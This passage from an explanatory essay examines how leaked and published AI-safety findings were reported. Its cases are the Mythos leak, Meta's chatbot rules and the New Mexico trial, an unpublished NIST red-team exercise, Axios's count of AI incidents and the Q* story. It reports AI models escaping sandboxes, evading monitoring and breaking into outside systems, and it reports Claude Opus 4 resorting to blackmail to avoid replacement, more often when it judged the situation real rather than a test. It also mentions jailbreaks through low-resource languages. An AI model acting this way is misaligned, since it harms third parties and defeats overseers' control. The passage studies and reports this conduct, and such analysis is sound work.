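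Shareholders had no such source, which probably explains why they reacted to the leak while the officials acted on the day of the announcement. SiliconANGLE reported that by late April the NSA and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had access to the model, and the Treasury was seeking it. Britain's AI Security Institute used its test results to remind organizations of basic precautions, such as installing security updates promptly and controlling who can log in to what.

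### What the drafts did to the official announcement

Anthropic officially announced the model eleven days after the fall in share prices. By then the public knew its name, its place above Opus and the claim that it was dangerous, but Anthropic could still add evidence and a plan.

Anthropic is unlikely to have created Project Glasswing to repair its reputation after the leak. When the company announced the project, many of its partners had already been using the model for several weeks, so the work had probably begun before Fortune's report or at about the same time. The drafts had also described a cautious release that started with cybersecurity.

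Some details changed between the drafts and the announcement. In the drafts, Anthropic wrote that the name Mythos evoked the "connective tissue" between ideas, while in the announcement it said the name referred to the stories through which civilizations make sense of the world. More importantly, the drafts mentioned gradually expanding access and an eventual general release, but in April Anthropic said it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available and first wanted better safeguards for models of this kind. The leak or a few more weeks of testing could have influenced that decision, but Anthropic has not said which did.

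The leaked drafts were an unfinished press release, so they showed what Anthropic intended to tell the public and were weak evidence of what its researchers believed. People often trust a leaked document more than a press release because they assume a company is franker in private, but that assumption fit these drafts poorly.

The early publicity probably did defenders little harm. Attackers learned that a powerful model existed, but the drafts did not list unpatched flaws. Software companies outside Anthropic's program got eleven extra days' notice, though they had nothing specific to fix.

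The other two incidents did more to undermine the official message. Daring Fireball's *Unauthorized Users in Discord Group Had Weekslong Access* (2026), a technology blog post, argues that letting a Discord group use Mythos was a colossal mistake if the model was as dangerous as Anthropic claimed, and that the company had exaggerated the danger if the access was no big deal. The post also asks why anyone should assume that foreign intelligence services had not got in too.

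The UK test had found that the model could take over a small, badly protected network. That is dangerous enough to justify restrictions, but it doesn't make every unauthorised user a catastrophe. The criticism of Anthropic's security still stands, because the company had said publicly that it was keeping the model from the wrong people and failed to do so on the first day.

### Whether a warning is also an advertisement

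In the week of Bloomberg's report, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called Anthropic's promotion of Mythos "fear-based marketing". The argument is that a company that describes its model as too dangerous to sell also tells customers, investors and governments that it has built something extraordinary. The warning gets far more attention than an ordinary product launch would, and outsiders can't test the claim because they can't use the model.

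Altman runs Anthropic's main competitor, so he had a motive to belittle the model, but people without that motive raised similar doubts. Lindner was unsure how much of the supposed danger was hype. Tim Mackey of the security company Black Duck told SiliconANGLE that Anthropic's message had effectively been a challenge, like a hacking contest won by getting access to Mythos. If he is right, the warning helped attract the kind of people who then got in.

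Anthropic had explained the warning in its announcement two weeks before Altman's remark. It argued that other developers would soon have models with the same abilities, possibly including some who would not release them safely. It said defenders therefore needed to start repairing their software at once, which they could hardly do without being told of the danger. The company also promised to disclose what it could within 90 days about its findings and the flaws the project had fixed.

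Anthropic backed this up with the $100 million in usage credits and a $4 million donation to groups that maintain open-source software. The donation is better evidence of sincerity, because credits for a company's own product cost it less than their face value and introduce large customers to the product. Holding back a general release was also a smaller sacrifice than it appeared, because the leaked drafts had described the model as very expensive to run. The announcement included only the safety reasons for the restriction, so the leak added useful information about it.

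Anthropic benefited from the publicity, but the charge of marketing doesn't settle whether the warning was accurate. Epoch AI concluded that the Mythos models' hacking abilities were not just hype, and that wide availability would probably force companies to repair flaws much faster. Anthropic released a successor, Mythos 5, in June, and since 6 October 2026 qualifying security professionals have been able to apply for access to Mythos 5.1.

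## Meta's chatbot tests and an unpublished US government red-team report

In August 2025, Reuters reported on the internal rules Meta's staff and contractors used to decide what its chatbots could say. Six months later, an expert witness in a New Mexico trial cited Meta's own test results on chatbots and children. Also in August 2025, Wired reported that testers had finished a study of flaws in four AI systems, including one of Meta's, but that the study had not been released.

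### Meta's rules for its chatbots

Meta's document, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", was more than 200 pages long and covered the company's assistant, Meta AI, and the chatbots on Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram. According to the Reuters account in Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, the document allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". One of the acceptable answers praised the body of a shirtless eight-year-old. The rules did forbid describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable.

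Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called the examples erroneous and said they contradicted the company's policies, which banned sexualized role play between adults and minors. But Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the document. Perhaps none of them read all 200 pages closely, but someone had decided which compliments to a child were acceptable and which were not, and that is hard to do by accident. Staff training a chatbot would presumably have followed the detailed examples.

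The rules on other subjects were similarly specific. Meta AI could write a false article about a living person if it added a disclaimer. It could also write a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people, despite a general ban on hate speech. If a user asked for a picture of a topless Taylor Swift, it could instead offer one of her holding an enormous fish. Evelyn Douek, who studies online speech regulation at Stanford, was puzzled that Meta allowed some of this. She distinguished between a platform that lets a user post troubling material and one that produces the material itself.

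The Wall Street Journal had already reported that Meta's chatbots flirted with teenagers. Reuters added that the company had approved such behavior in a written document. The document did not show how often the chatbots behaved this way, and Meta had noted in it that an acceptable answer was not necessarily an ideal one.

Meta removed the passages on romance with children because Reuters asked about them, before the article made them public. The company had not revised other passages that Reuters flagged, and it refused to share the new version, so outsiders had to rely on Meta's account of the current rules.

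In a letter to Meta, Senator Ed Markey wrote that it was "inexplicable" that the company had ever included the rule. He also pointed out that Meta claimed to keep children off its platforms while repeatedly giving examples involving them, and he again urged the company to stop minors from using its chatbots. Markey could quote Meta's own instructions, whereas the senators who wrote to the company about LLaMA in 2023 had to argue from what a leaked model might do.

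After deleting the passages, Meta also stopped its chatbots from discussing self-harm or romance with teenagers, according to The Decoder's *Meta updates its AI chatbots to block conversations with teens* (2025). Meta later barred teenagers from its AI characters altogether, according to The Decoder's *Meta secretly tested ChatGPT, Gemini and Character.AI*.

The leak gave abusers very little, because anyone could already talk to the chatbots and see how they responded. It was more useful to people who wanted to hold Meta to a standard. The programmer and blogger Willison (2025) understood why Meta kept the document confidential but found the secrecy frustrating, because such documents are among the best available descriptions of how these systems should behave.

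### The test results in the New Mexico trial

New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, had sued Meta in 2023, mostly over Facebook and Instagram. He accused the company of designing products to addict young users and of failing to protect children from sexual exploitation. Damon McCoy, a professor at New York University, was an expert witness in the case. According to NYU Tandon's *Meta Largely Fails to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots*, he cited internal tests in which Meta's chatbots violated its content policies up to 67% of the time.

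"Up to" indicates that 67% was the highest of several failure rates. If testers tried 100 prompts in each of three categories and the chatbot failed on 67, 20 and 5 of them, its overall failure rate would be 31%. If it failed on 67, 65 and 60, the overall rate would be 64%. "Up to 67%" would be accurate in both cases. Even a 64% failure rate in red-team tests wouldn't mean that two in three ordinary conversations go wrong.

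The tested product had also not been released, as Axios stated in its 16 February headline, *Unreleased Meta product didn't protect kids from exploitation, tests found* (2026). The university used the present tense in its headline and didn't mention in its summary that the product was unreleased. Parents who read only the university's version would reasonably think the tests were of the chatbot already on their child's phone.

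Meta's next step matters more than the exact percentage. The tests worked as intended if the company held the product back because of the results, but the results would be damning if it launched something similar without fixing the failures.

A company's failure rate also depends on how it defines failure. If the testers had applied the leaked content standards as they stood before August 2025, a chatbot that held a romantic conversation with a child would have passed, at least if it avoided the forbidden descriptions. Stricter rules could have raised the failure rate without any change in the chatbot's behavior, so outsiders need to see the rules as well as the rate.

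New Mexico Courts' *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) says the court heard the case in two phases. The jury trial, from 2 February to 24 March, concerned unfair business practices. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *New Mexico jury says Meta harms children's mental health and safety* (2026) reports that jurors found thousands of violations and set a penalty of $375 million. They decided that Meta had knowingly harmed children's mental health and had hidden what it knew about sexual exploitation on Facebook and Instagram. The size of the penalty doesn't show how much the chatbot tests influenced the jurors.

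In May, Judge Bryan Biedscheid heard the second phase without a jury, and on 6 August he ruled that Meta had created a public nuisance. *Meta ordered to pay $567 million in New Mexico* (Hay, Knauth and Novak Jones, 2026) reports that his order will last five years and that Meta plans to appeal. Among other things, Meta must prevent its chatbots from having "romantic or sexualized interactions" with children in the state and stop adults there from using the chatbots to simulate or discuss such interactions with a child.

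The order on children nearly reverses the leaked rule. The judge could easily have reached the same conclusion without the leak, so the similarity doesn't prove that he relied on it. By August 2026 Meta said it had long since dropped the rule, so the order may have changed little about how the chatbots answered children. But a company can't change a court order without telling anyone, as it can with an internal policy. According to WTOP News' *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026), Torrez considered the limits on chatbots one of the most important parts of the ruling.

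### The government exercise that nobody published

The withheld study came from a public red-teaming event on 24–26 October 2024, at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia. Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025), in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, say the nonprofit Humane Intelligence organized it with an "undisclosed U.S. government partner". The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, relaying Wired's report, says the event was part of a program at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

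Humane Intelligence recruited the testers through an online contest open to any adult living in the United States. It chose the event's red-teamers from the 30 highest scorers among the 457 people who enrolled, and split them into two teams. The Decoder's figure of about 40 researchers may include other attendees. The teams attacked four systems that companies had volunteered: Meta's Llama, the modeling platform Anote, Synthesia's video avatar generator, and a security product from Robust Intelligence, now part of Cisco.

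The teams worked through six categories of risk from a NIST framework called AI 600-1. They looked for weaknesses in the systems and judged whether the framework was useful for this kind of testing. Some of its categories turned out to be too vague.

Testers found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards. Those who asked in Russian, Marathi, Telugu or Gujarati got Llama to explain how to join terrorist groups. Testers also got other systems to reveal personal data or give guidance for cyberattacks. The blog post *Red Teaming 2*, written by a humanities PhD who took part, says that people could often get around the safeguards with ordinary language, so developers now have to worry about more than technical experts.

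The 30 people found 139 methods in two days, a little more than two per person per day, which suggests that the safeguards were not very hard to defeat. The count leaves out failed attempts, though, so it doesn't give a failure rate. Finding 139 methods in 200 attempts would indicate far weaker systems than finding them in 20,000.

The testers wrote up their results, but the report was never published. Several people told Wired that officials withheld it to avoid conflict with the incoming Trump administration. One anonymous participant suspected the reason was political resistance to work on diversity. Another theory was that the government had shifted its attention to AI-enabled weapons of mass destruction. NIST and the Commerce Department, which oversees it, declined to comment.

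The political explanation is plausible but unproven. It comes from unnamed people, and a former NIST employee told Wired that publishing such studies had been "very difficult" even under President Biden. A participant's later blog post, *unofficial publication* (2025), dates the matter to January 2025 and invites readers to draw their own conclusions, but gives no evidence of motive. In July 2025, the new administration's AI action plan called for much the same kind of testing, but also for NIST to remove terms such as "misinformation" from its framework.

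NIST did publish a related study under Trump, in November 2025. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) covered seven applications from five organizations. Its red-teamers had to make a chatbot reveal the endings of TV shows, suggest recipes with forbidden ingredients or invent travel information. These tasks stood in for more serious failures. A spoiler, for example, represented private or dangerous information. The study's publication suggests that the administration was not determined to suppress all red-teaming, though this report was much less embarrassing than one about terrorist recruitment.

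Readers can calculate the failure rate from the published study. The appendices of NIST (2025) list 964 judgments by people who read the conversations and decided whether a safeguard had failed. They answered yes 185 times and no 445 times, and reached no clear answer in the other 334 cases. The failure rate is therefore 19% of all judgments, or 29% of those with a clear answer. NIST also asked red-teamers how many attacks they had tried and how many had worked. A reporter given only the 29% figure could not have calculated the 19% figure, and the public has even less information about the 139 methods.

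NIST could have published the testers' complaints about vague categories and a summary of the flaws they found, without the exact prompts. Meta could not repair copies of Llama that people had already downloaded, so a detailed list of working attacks would have stayed useful to criminals. But developers building on Llama needed to know that its safeguards were weaker in Marathi so they could add their own filters. The testers' complaints would have helped other red-teamers without endangering anyone.

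### Why the rule was the easiest to understand

Most readers wanted to know whether Meta approved of romantic chats with children, and they could tell from the company's rule without needing a sample size. Reporters could also shorten the rule without changing its meaning. Jackson's (2025) headline, *Meta AI Allowed ‘Romantic or Sensual’ Chats With Children*, was both alarming and correct. But dropping one word from the headline about the test results made it describe a prototype as a product.

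The rule alone did not prove that any child had such a conversation. The earlier newspaper reports were better evidence, as was Stone's admission that Meta had enforced its ban inconsistently.

The New Mexico test results can support the claim that Meta knew a product was failing before it launched, which is serious if the company was meanwhile telling parents that similar products were safe. The results are weak evidence about the chatbots children were using. Common Sense Media (2025), a US nonprofit, had better evidence on that point because it tested the Meta AI assistant available to users as young as 13. It recommended that nobody under 18 use the assistant, after finding that it readily promoted suicide, self-harm and eating disorders.

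The government exercise showed that skilled testers could get past the safeguards of four systems in late 2024. Wired's readers also had good reason to believe that someone had withheld a finished report. Readers can't tell from the number 139 which of the four systems was the safest, or learn much from it about the current products, which the companies have probably changed since then.

### Does exposure discourage testing?

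A company whose test results appear in court may decide to run fewer tests. It could also tell staff to stop writing down the results, or have its lawyers commission the tests in the hope of keeping them confidential. The New Mexico results illustrate why people worry about this. The public should want Meta to test chatbots before launch, but doing so led to a headline about how badly the company protects children, which may well make managers more reluctant to test the next prototype.

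The worry is strongest in cases about deception, where it matters what a company knew. If Meta had never run the tests, the state could not have used them to show that it knew of the failures. But Meta could also have protected itself by being open about the results, and it claimed to have done something like this. Bloomberg Government's *Meta Says Child Safety Isn’t Guaranteed in New Mexico AG’s Trial* (2026) quotes its lawyer telling the jury that Meta had repeatedly warned parents that harmful content gets past its safeguards: "Meta disclosed this, it did not deceive anyone." The jury evidently didn't think the warnings were enough. Still, the defense shows that the legal danger comes largely from the gap between what a company finds and what it tells people, which a company can narrow without giving up testing.

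Ignorance also helps a company less in a nuisance case. Biedscheid compared Meta's platforms to a factory whose pollution harms everyone nearby, and a factory pollutes whether or not it measures its smoke. Skipping tests also makes a company more likely to launch a product that hurts people and leads to a lawsuit.

The cost of the two New Mexico judgments is unlikely to make Meta stop testing its chatbots. They total $942 million, about six days of its roughly $60 billion profit in 2025, and its share price hardly moved. Other lawsuits could change that, since more than 40 states and over 1,300 school districts have filed nuisance claims against social media companies. But those cases are mostly about social media, and refusing to test a chatbot wouldn't end them.

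Meta tested its competitors' chatbots with thousands of prompts written from a child's point of view, without telling the companies. According to The Decoder, growing concern about teenagers and chatbots probably drove the tests. Character.AI, one of the companies, objected that they broke its terms of service. Public concern may therefore have led to more testing, although a bad result for a competitor's chatbot is much less dangerous to Meta than a bad result for its own.

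However, the public would probably not have learned of the New Mexico results without the lawsuit. Common Sense Media could test a chatbot that was already available, but it couldn't test an unreleased one or find out what Meta knew. Kennedy and colleagues add that in-house red teams may lack variety and tend to use the developer's categories of harm instead of those that users would choose. Meta's leaked rules are an example of how a developer's own definitions of harm can go wrong.

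The case for exposure is therefore strongest when a company has launched a product it knew was failing. It is weaker when the company held back a prototype. In that case, a court should at least make public what the company did after the tests, so that people can distinguish developers that fix failures from those that ignore them.

Voluntary exercises are more fragile than lawsuits because companies can decline to take part. Meta and the other three developers had applied to join the 2024 event and sent representatives. Less than a year later, the press named them beside a list of failures, without the full report that might have put those failures in context. NIST's published study gave example scores for "Application A", "Application B" and "Application C" without naming the developers. This anonymity frustrates customers, who can't tell which product to avoid, but it may keep companies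 volunteering.

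## The report of tens of thousands of AI security incidents

Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, an Axios article published on 26 September 2026, that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents involving the companies' frontier models. Unlike Meta's 67%, this figure was a count with no percentage. It came from unnamed sources, and no document accompanied it.

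### What the sources counted

An incident was a case in which a model "took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic". The sources' examples included getting around guardrails, hijacking websites, setting up message boards, trying to avoid monitoring and escaping from sandboxes, which are closed-off environments where developers run models so that the models' actions can't affect anything outside.

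The incidents had happened in recent months, some in the real world and some in internal tests, including a kind of red-teaming. The count included both failed and successful attempts, and most incidents had caused no known real-world harm. The sources expected the total to grow, perhaps well beyond tens of thousands.

This category is much broader than attacks on somebody's system, which is what most people would take "security incident" in the headline to mean. It also includes cases where a model tried and failed to get past a restriction in a test designed to tempt it. The phrase "would consider" is loose too, because it doesn't mean that an outside evaluator had looked at any particular case.

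OpenAI and Anthropic may not count security incidents the same way. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) reported in August that the industry had no standard way to report security failures by AI agents, which are models that carry out computer tasks on their own. A coalition of more than 120 organizations, including Nvidia, Cisco and CrowdStrike, was drafting a standard.

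An earlier review at Anthropic shows how the number of incidents can depend on what is counted as one. The Decoder's *Anthropic follows OpenAI in admitting its Claude models reached out* reports that the company checked 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had got into systems it wasn't supposed to reach. Anthropic described these as three incidents, since in four of the runs the same model had attacked the same company. Both counts are correct, but the choice would matter far more for the break-in at Hugging Face, which could count as one incident or as several hundred, one for each agent that took part.

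### Why a count is not a rate

Like the figure of 139 methods from the government's red-team exercise, the Axios count doesn't give a failure rate, because the sources left out the number of runs. Even if there were exactly 20,000 incidents and no run produced more than one, the rate would still depend on that number.

| Number of runs | Share of runs with an incident |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | 20% |
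| 500,000 | 4% |
| 1.3 million | 1.5% |
| 481 million | 0.004% |

A count of "tens of thousands" of incidents is consistent with every row, from the first, where the models misbehave constantly, to the last, where they misbehave about once in 24,000 runs.

Mills's sources said that Anthropic and other companies do hundreds of thousands of test runs or more, so even a small percentage can produce tens of thousands of incidents. She also cited Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, which had come out that week and reported that the model tried to escape a sandbox in 1.5% of test runs.

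If 1.5% of runs produced an incident, 500,000 runs would produce 7,500 incidents. Reaching 10,000 would take about 670,000 runs, and reaching 20,000 would take about 1.3 million. At this rate, "hundreds of thousands" of runs is barely enough to produce tens of thousands of incidents, unless each company ran that many or the phrase "or more" stands for many more runs.

But there is no good reason to expect the 1.5% to apply to the whole count. According to Mills, Anthropic emphasized that the figure came from adversarial experiments in which the model could not complete the task without leaving the sandbox. A well-behaved model would have had to give up or report the problem. In most ordinary work, a model can finish the job without breaking rules, so it has less reason to break them.

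The true rate could also be higher than 1.5%. That figure covers one kind of misbehavior by one model, whereas the sources counted several kinds by models from two companies. The model was also Anthropic's newest, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that it was much less likely than other recent models to act outside the boundaries it had been given. Many of the incidents under investigation presumably involved older models.

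The number of incidents also depends heavily on the design of the test. In November, *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) reported that recent Claude models reached outside deliberately weakened sandboxes in a fifth to a third of cases. At those rates, 60,000 to 100,000 runs would produce 20,000 incidents.

The 1.5% is Anthropic's own measurement, and the outside check on Opus 5.5 doesn't confirm it. Anthropic named METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, among the external evaluators that tested the model before release. But METR (2026) studied how much the model could speed up AI research, and said it did not attempt in its summary to assess alignment, meaning whether the model behaves as its developers intend.

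### More testing produces more incidents

An incident count also rises when a company tests more. In a hypothetical million runs, a developer's staff might try to provoke misbehavior in 50,000 and succeed 20% of the time, producing 10,000 incidents. If the model misbehaves in 0.1% of the other 950,000 runs, which are ordinary tasks, that adds 950. More than 90% of the 10,950 incidents would then come from 5% of the runs.

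The next month the developer doubles the number of provocative runs to 100,000 and cuts the ordinary ones to 900,000. The total rises to 20,900. The model hasn't changed, but a newspaper could correctly report that incidents had nearly doubled. A rival that did no provocative testing would have only 1,000 incidents in a million runs and would look about twenty times safer. If the press and politicians judge companies by such totals, the company that does the least provocative testing will look safest.

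The total also depends on how thoroughly a company searches its records. Anthropic's July review missed a set of runs that had also had internet access, and in August the company found a fourth incident among them, dating from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, or records of what a model did. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company first scanned for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, which flagged 9.2 million transcripts. Claude then reviewed those and found the four known incidents again, but no others as serious.

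Someone who leaked the first-stage result could have truthfully said that Anthropic was examining 9.2 million suspicious transcripts, but the figure would have been almost useless because a web address in a transcript is not misbehavior. The companies were still investigating, so the Axios sources may have been describing cases between a first flag and a confirmed finding. If so, the total could shrink as well as grow.

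A large denominator can also mislead readers, by making failures look rarer than they are. *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026) gives both numbers in its headline, and dividing one by the other gives a failure rate of less than one in 100 million. But many of the 481 million runs had nothing to do with hacking, and in many the model probably had no way to reach the internet. All four incidents came from cybersecurity tests built by the same outside partner, in which the models had internet access by mistake. The number of runs with that fault would be a much better denominator. The 141,006 runs in the first review come closer, because Anthropic selected runs in which it believed Claude could have had internet access.

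### What the headlines kept

The number spread quickly, and most outlets repeated it but left out different parts of the explanation. None of the headlines from Axios and six other outlets mentioned that most of the incidents had caused no known harm.

The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Probe Tens Of Thousands Of AI Model Security Incidents* was among the more careful versions. It reported that there was no known harm, that the incidents came from both tests and real use, how many runs there were, and the conditions behind the 1.5%. But it called the incidents "security breaches" and said they had increased rapidly over the past few weeks. The clear increase was in the number of disclosures, mostly from OpenAI, and some of those concerned events from months earlier. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic Investigate Tens Of Thousands Of AI Incidents* also explained the 1.5% properly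 and pointed out that a small percentage of many runs is a large number.

Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands* mentioned the failed attempts and the red-teaming but changed the original wording in two small ways. It described steps that evaluators "would consider" problematic as actions that independent evaluators had flagged, which makes the count sound as if outsiders had checked it. It also described incidents not known to have caused harm as "yet to cause" it, which rules out the undiscovered harm that the original wording allowed for and suggests that harm is coming.

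Digital Trends' *AI giants are probing ‘tens of thousands’ of security incidents* blamed "rogue AI" in its headline. It mentioned that some incidents were ordinary red-teaming and that some attempts had succeeded, but omitted that others had failed, that most had done no known harm, and that the companies carry out an enormous number of runs.

Mother Jones' *Rest assured* (2026) made the number seem more certain than it was and understated how worrying some of the incidents were. Its headline attributed the number to AI companies, which would have led readers to think the companies had confirmed it, but Axios had attributed it to unnamed sources. The article then described the incidents as behavior that the companies facilitate for internal safety testing, which leaves out the ones that happened in the real world.

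Politicians seem to have made little use of the number. Common Dreams' *AI Giants Probe 'Tens of Thousands' of Security Incidents* (2026), from a progressive news site, linked it to fresh calls for government action, but those calls had begun before the Axios report. OpenAI's disclosures that week named victims, including government agencies, and politicians can build a speech around a named victim more easily than around an anonymous total.

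These outlets all had Mills's article to work from. It included nearly every qualification a careful reader would want, but these were in the body and the number was in the headline. Someone at a developer who gives a reporter a total like this should expect most people to hear only the total.

### What the count does show

Despite these caveats, the number is still informative. If the sources were right, problematic behavior was common in absolute terms, and OpenAI had disclosed only a small sample of it. Mills reported that the undisclosed incidents varied in severity and were comparable to the disclosed ones. Some people at OpenAI considered the Hugging Face break-in a one-off and expected later disclosures to be less severe. They may be right about the severity, but a total in the tens of thousands makes it hard to believe that misbehavior itself is unusual.

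The absolute number of incidents also determines how much work investigators have. If a person needs 15 minutes to review one incident, 20,000 incidents take 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years of full-time work for one reviewer. A company can divide the work among many people or give much of it to another model, as Anthropic did, but using a model requires trusting its judgment. Sam Altman admitted that OpenAI's review had not been as fast as the company would have liked. He mentioned petabytes of activity logs. One petabyte is about a thousand times the size of the trillion-parameter model in the earlier example.

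A low rate is also less reassuring when a single success can do serious damage. If each attempt has a one-in-10,000 chance of escaping, 20,000 independent attempts will produce two escapes on average, with about an 86% chance of at least one. Executives told Mills that models often get past guardrails with a technique no human had thought of. Each failed attempt in the count is a sign that the model was looking for such a technique.

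Some of the behavior had already affected real systems. OpenAI's agents had posted 53 images from ChatGPT users on public image-hosting sites, broken into a Medicare statistics portal in Australia, and interacted with US government websites in ways the company had not expected. OpenAI did not consider its agents' actions on the US sites breaches. Anthropic's four incidents also involved real third-party systems.

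Anthropic's four incidents and the Hugging Face break-in all began as tests, but they became serious because the computers at the other end belonged to someone else. The tens of thousands of incidents therefore can't be sorted neatly into harmless tests and dangerous real-world events. A more useful breakdown would give the number of incidents in which a model reached a system outside the developer's control, and how many of those attempts succeeded. If even one in a thousand of 20,000 incidents reached an outside system, that would be 20 organizations or people who might not know about it. The public therefore has good reason to want this breakdown, which the sources did not supply.

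### The 84% blackmail result

A published figure can lose its context as easily as a leaked one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, released in May 2025, included a test of how Opus 4 would respond to the threat of replacement. Anthropic published this result itself, along with a description of the test.

The testers had Opus 4 act as an assistant at a fictional company. It read emails suggesting that a new AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an extramarital affair. The testers also instructed it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. Even when the emails indicated that the replacement would be more capable and share the model's values, Opus 4 tried to blackmail the engineer in 84% of runs by threatening to reveal the affair.

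Anthropic had deliberately limited the model to blackmailing the engineer or accepting its replacement. When the model had more options, it strongly preferred ethical ones, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers. The 84% therefore applies only to the two-option test, just as the 10% on the leaked slide applies only to the earlier hypothetical case.

TechCrunch ran the headline that the model "turns to blackmail when engineers try to take it offline". This fairly summarizes the fictional plot, but it reads as if the events happened at Anthropic's offices. The following year, the newsletter *GPT-5.3 and Claude Opus 4.6* recalled that Claude "would blackmail researchers" in extreme situations, but the target had been an invented engineer, and no researcher had received a threat.

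Anthropic's follow-up study, *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), tested 16 models from several developers in similar scenarios. In one version, Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail 96% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so 80% of the time. The behavior was therefore not unique to Claude, and Anthropic had looked worse than its competitors in the May headlines mainly because it had published first. The company said it knew of no such behavior in real use.

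In the same study, Opus 4 sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it thought the situation was real, and sometimes that it was a test. It resorted to blackmail in 55.1% of the runs in which it said the situation was real, and in only 6.5% of those in which it said it was being tested. What a model writes doesn't prove what it would do, but this difference makes the test harder to dismiss as artificial. It suggests that an artificial scenario could make a model look better than it is, as well as worse.

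The blackmail result and the Axios count were shortened in much the same way, so leaking can't be the main cause of the shortening. Anyone who doubted the blackmail headlines in 2025 could open the system card and learn within minutes that the company was fictional and the choices were limited. Other researchers could also run similar tests on other models. Nobody could check the Axios count of tens of thousands in these ways, because there was no list of incidents, no number of runs and only a one-sentence definition.

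### How people read such numbers

Research on other kinds of risk suggests that many readers would misjudge the risk even with a careful headline. In *When a 12.86% Mortality Is More Dangerous than 24.14%*, Yamagishi (1997) had people rate how risky various causes of death were. They rated cancer as riskier when told that it killed 1,286 people out of 10,000 than when told that it killed 24.14 out of 100, although the second rate is nearly twice as high. They reacted to the big number and paid too little attention to the total. Readers told of "tens of thousands of incidents" had a big number and no total.

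Percentages cause a different problem because people can understand the number without knowing what it is a percentage of. Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005), in *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, asked pedestrians in five cities what that forecast meant. Forecasters mean that it rains on three out of ten days like tomorrow, but a majority chose this answer only in New York. In the four European cities, the most common answer was that it would rain for 30% of the time, followed by rain over 30% of the area.

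Neither experiment was about AI, and people may read a story about misbehaving machines differently from a weather forecast. Still, readers could make a mistake much like the second one with the blackmail result, by thinking that 84% refers to all the times someone switches Claude off rather than to runs of one fictional scenario. Developers could make this less likely by putting the situation and the number in the same sentence. "When the only way to finish a task was to leave the sandbox, the model tried to leave in 15 of every 1,000 runs" is longer than "1.5%" but much harder to quote without the condition.

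## Anonymous accounts of unreleased models said to be too dangerous

Outsiders cannot test a model that only its developer's staff can use, so when unnamed sources describe one, readers have to trust the sources' judgment as well as their honesty. Between 2023 and 2026, the press published three prominent stories of this kind, about Q*, GPT-6.1 Astra, and the unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic. The developers have since published enough to check parts of these stories.

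### Q* and the letter to OpenAI's board

On 22 November 2023, the day after Sam Altman returned as OpenAI's chief executive, *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (Tong, Dastin and Hu, 2023) reported a possible reason why the board had fired him. Two sources told Reuters that several researchers had written to the board about a discovery that could threaten humanity. The project was called Q* (pronounced "Q-star"). One source said that, with vast computing resources, the model could solve some math problems at the level of grade-school students. Researchers were excited because the chatbots of the time predicted likely words and were unreliable on problems with only one right answer.

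The reporters said they had not seen the letter and could not verify the model's abilities, and their sources called the letter one factor in a longer list of grievances. The original story's web address contains the much stronger claim that Altman's ouster was "precipitated by" the letter. Reuters soon used a headline saying only that the letter came before the firing.

In Reuters' later version (2023), one source said OpenAI had acknowledged the project and the letter in a message to staff, which also seemed to confirm the story. But OpenAI's spokesperson said the message only alerted employees to coming media stories, without commenting on their accuracy. If so, the message was describing Reuters' own reporting, not independently confirming it.

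Hetzner (2023) wrote in Fortune that the breakthrough "may have contributed" to the firing, which was fair. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Board Didn't Receive A Letter About Q* went much further and made a claim that Reuters had not: that the board had reportedly fired Altman to stop him from releasing a model that threatened humanity.

Other anonymous people soon contradicted the story. The Decoder reports that a source told The Verge the board never received such a letter. AllSides' *OpenAI Board Never Received Warning Letter About AI Breakthrough* (2023) carries a report in which two people familiar with the board's thinking agreed, and added that it wasn't clear anyone had written one. Nobody seems to have published the letter since. Helen Toner, one of the directors who removed Altman, gave her reasons on the record in May 2024. *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner,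 2024) put in its headline her complaint that the board had learned about ChatGPT on Twitter, which concerns what Altman told his directors and has nothing to do with a dangerous model.

The research itself was probably real. The technology site BGR reported that Altman declined to discuss Q* but called the story an "unfortunate leak", which suggests that it was not made up. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), recalls a project called RLSlow that produced its first convincing results in mid-2023. The results persuaded him that OpenAI could scale up the training of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. He and a colleague spent that night at the office, trying to accept that they would live to see machines smarter than people and wondering how to alert everyone else.

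Pachocki doesn't mention Q* in that passage, so the connection is an inference from the dates and the subject. If RLSlow and Q* were the same work, Reuters' sources were right that a modest-looking result had shaken OpenAI's researchers. Their account of the board's decision remains unproven, and people who know a research result well may know little about why a board fired someone.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and a named safety official

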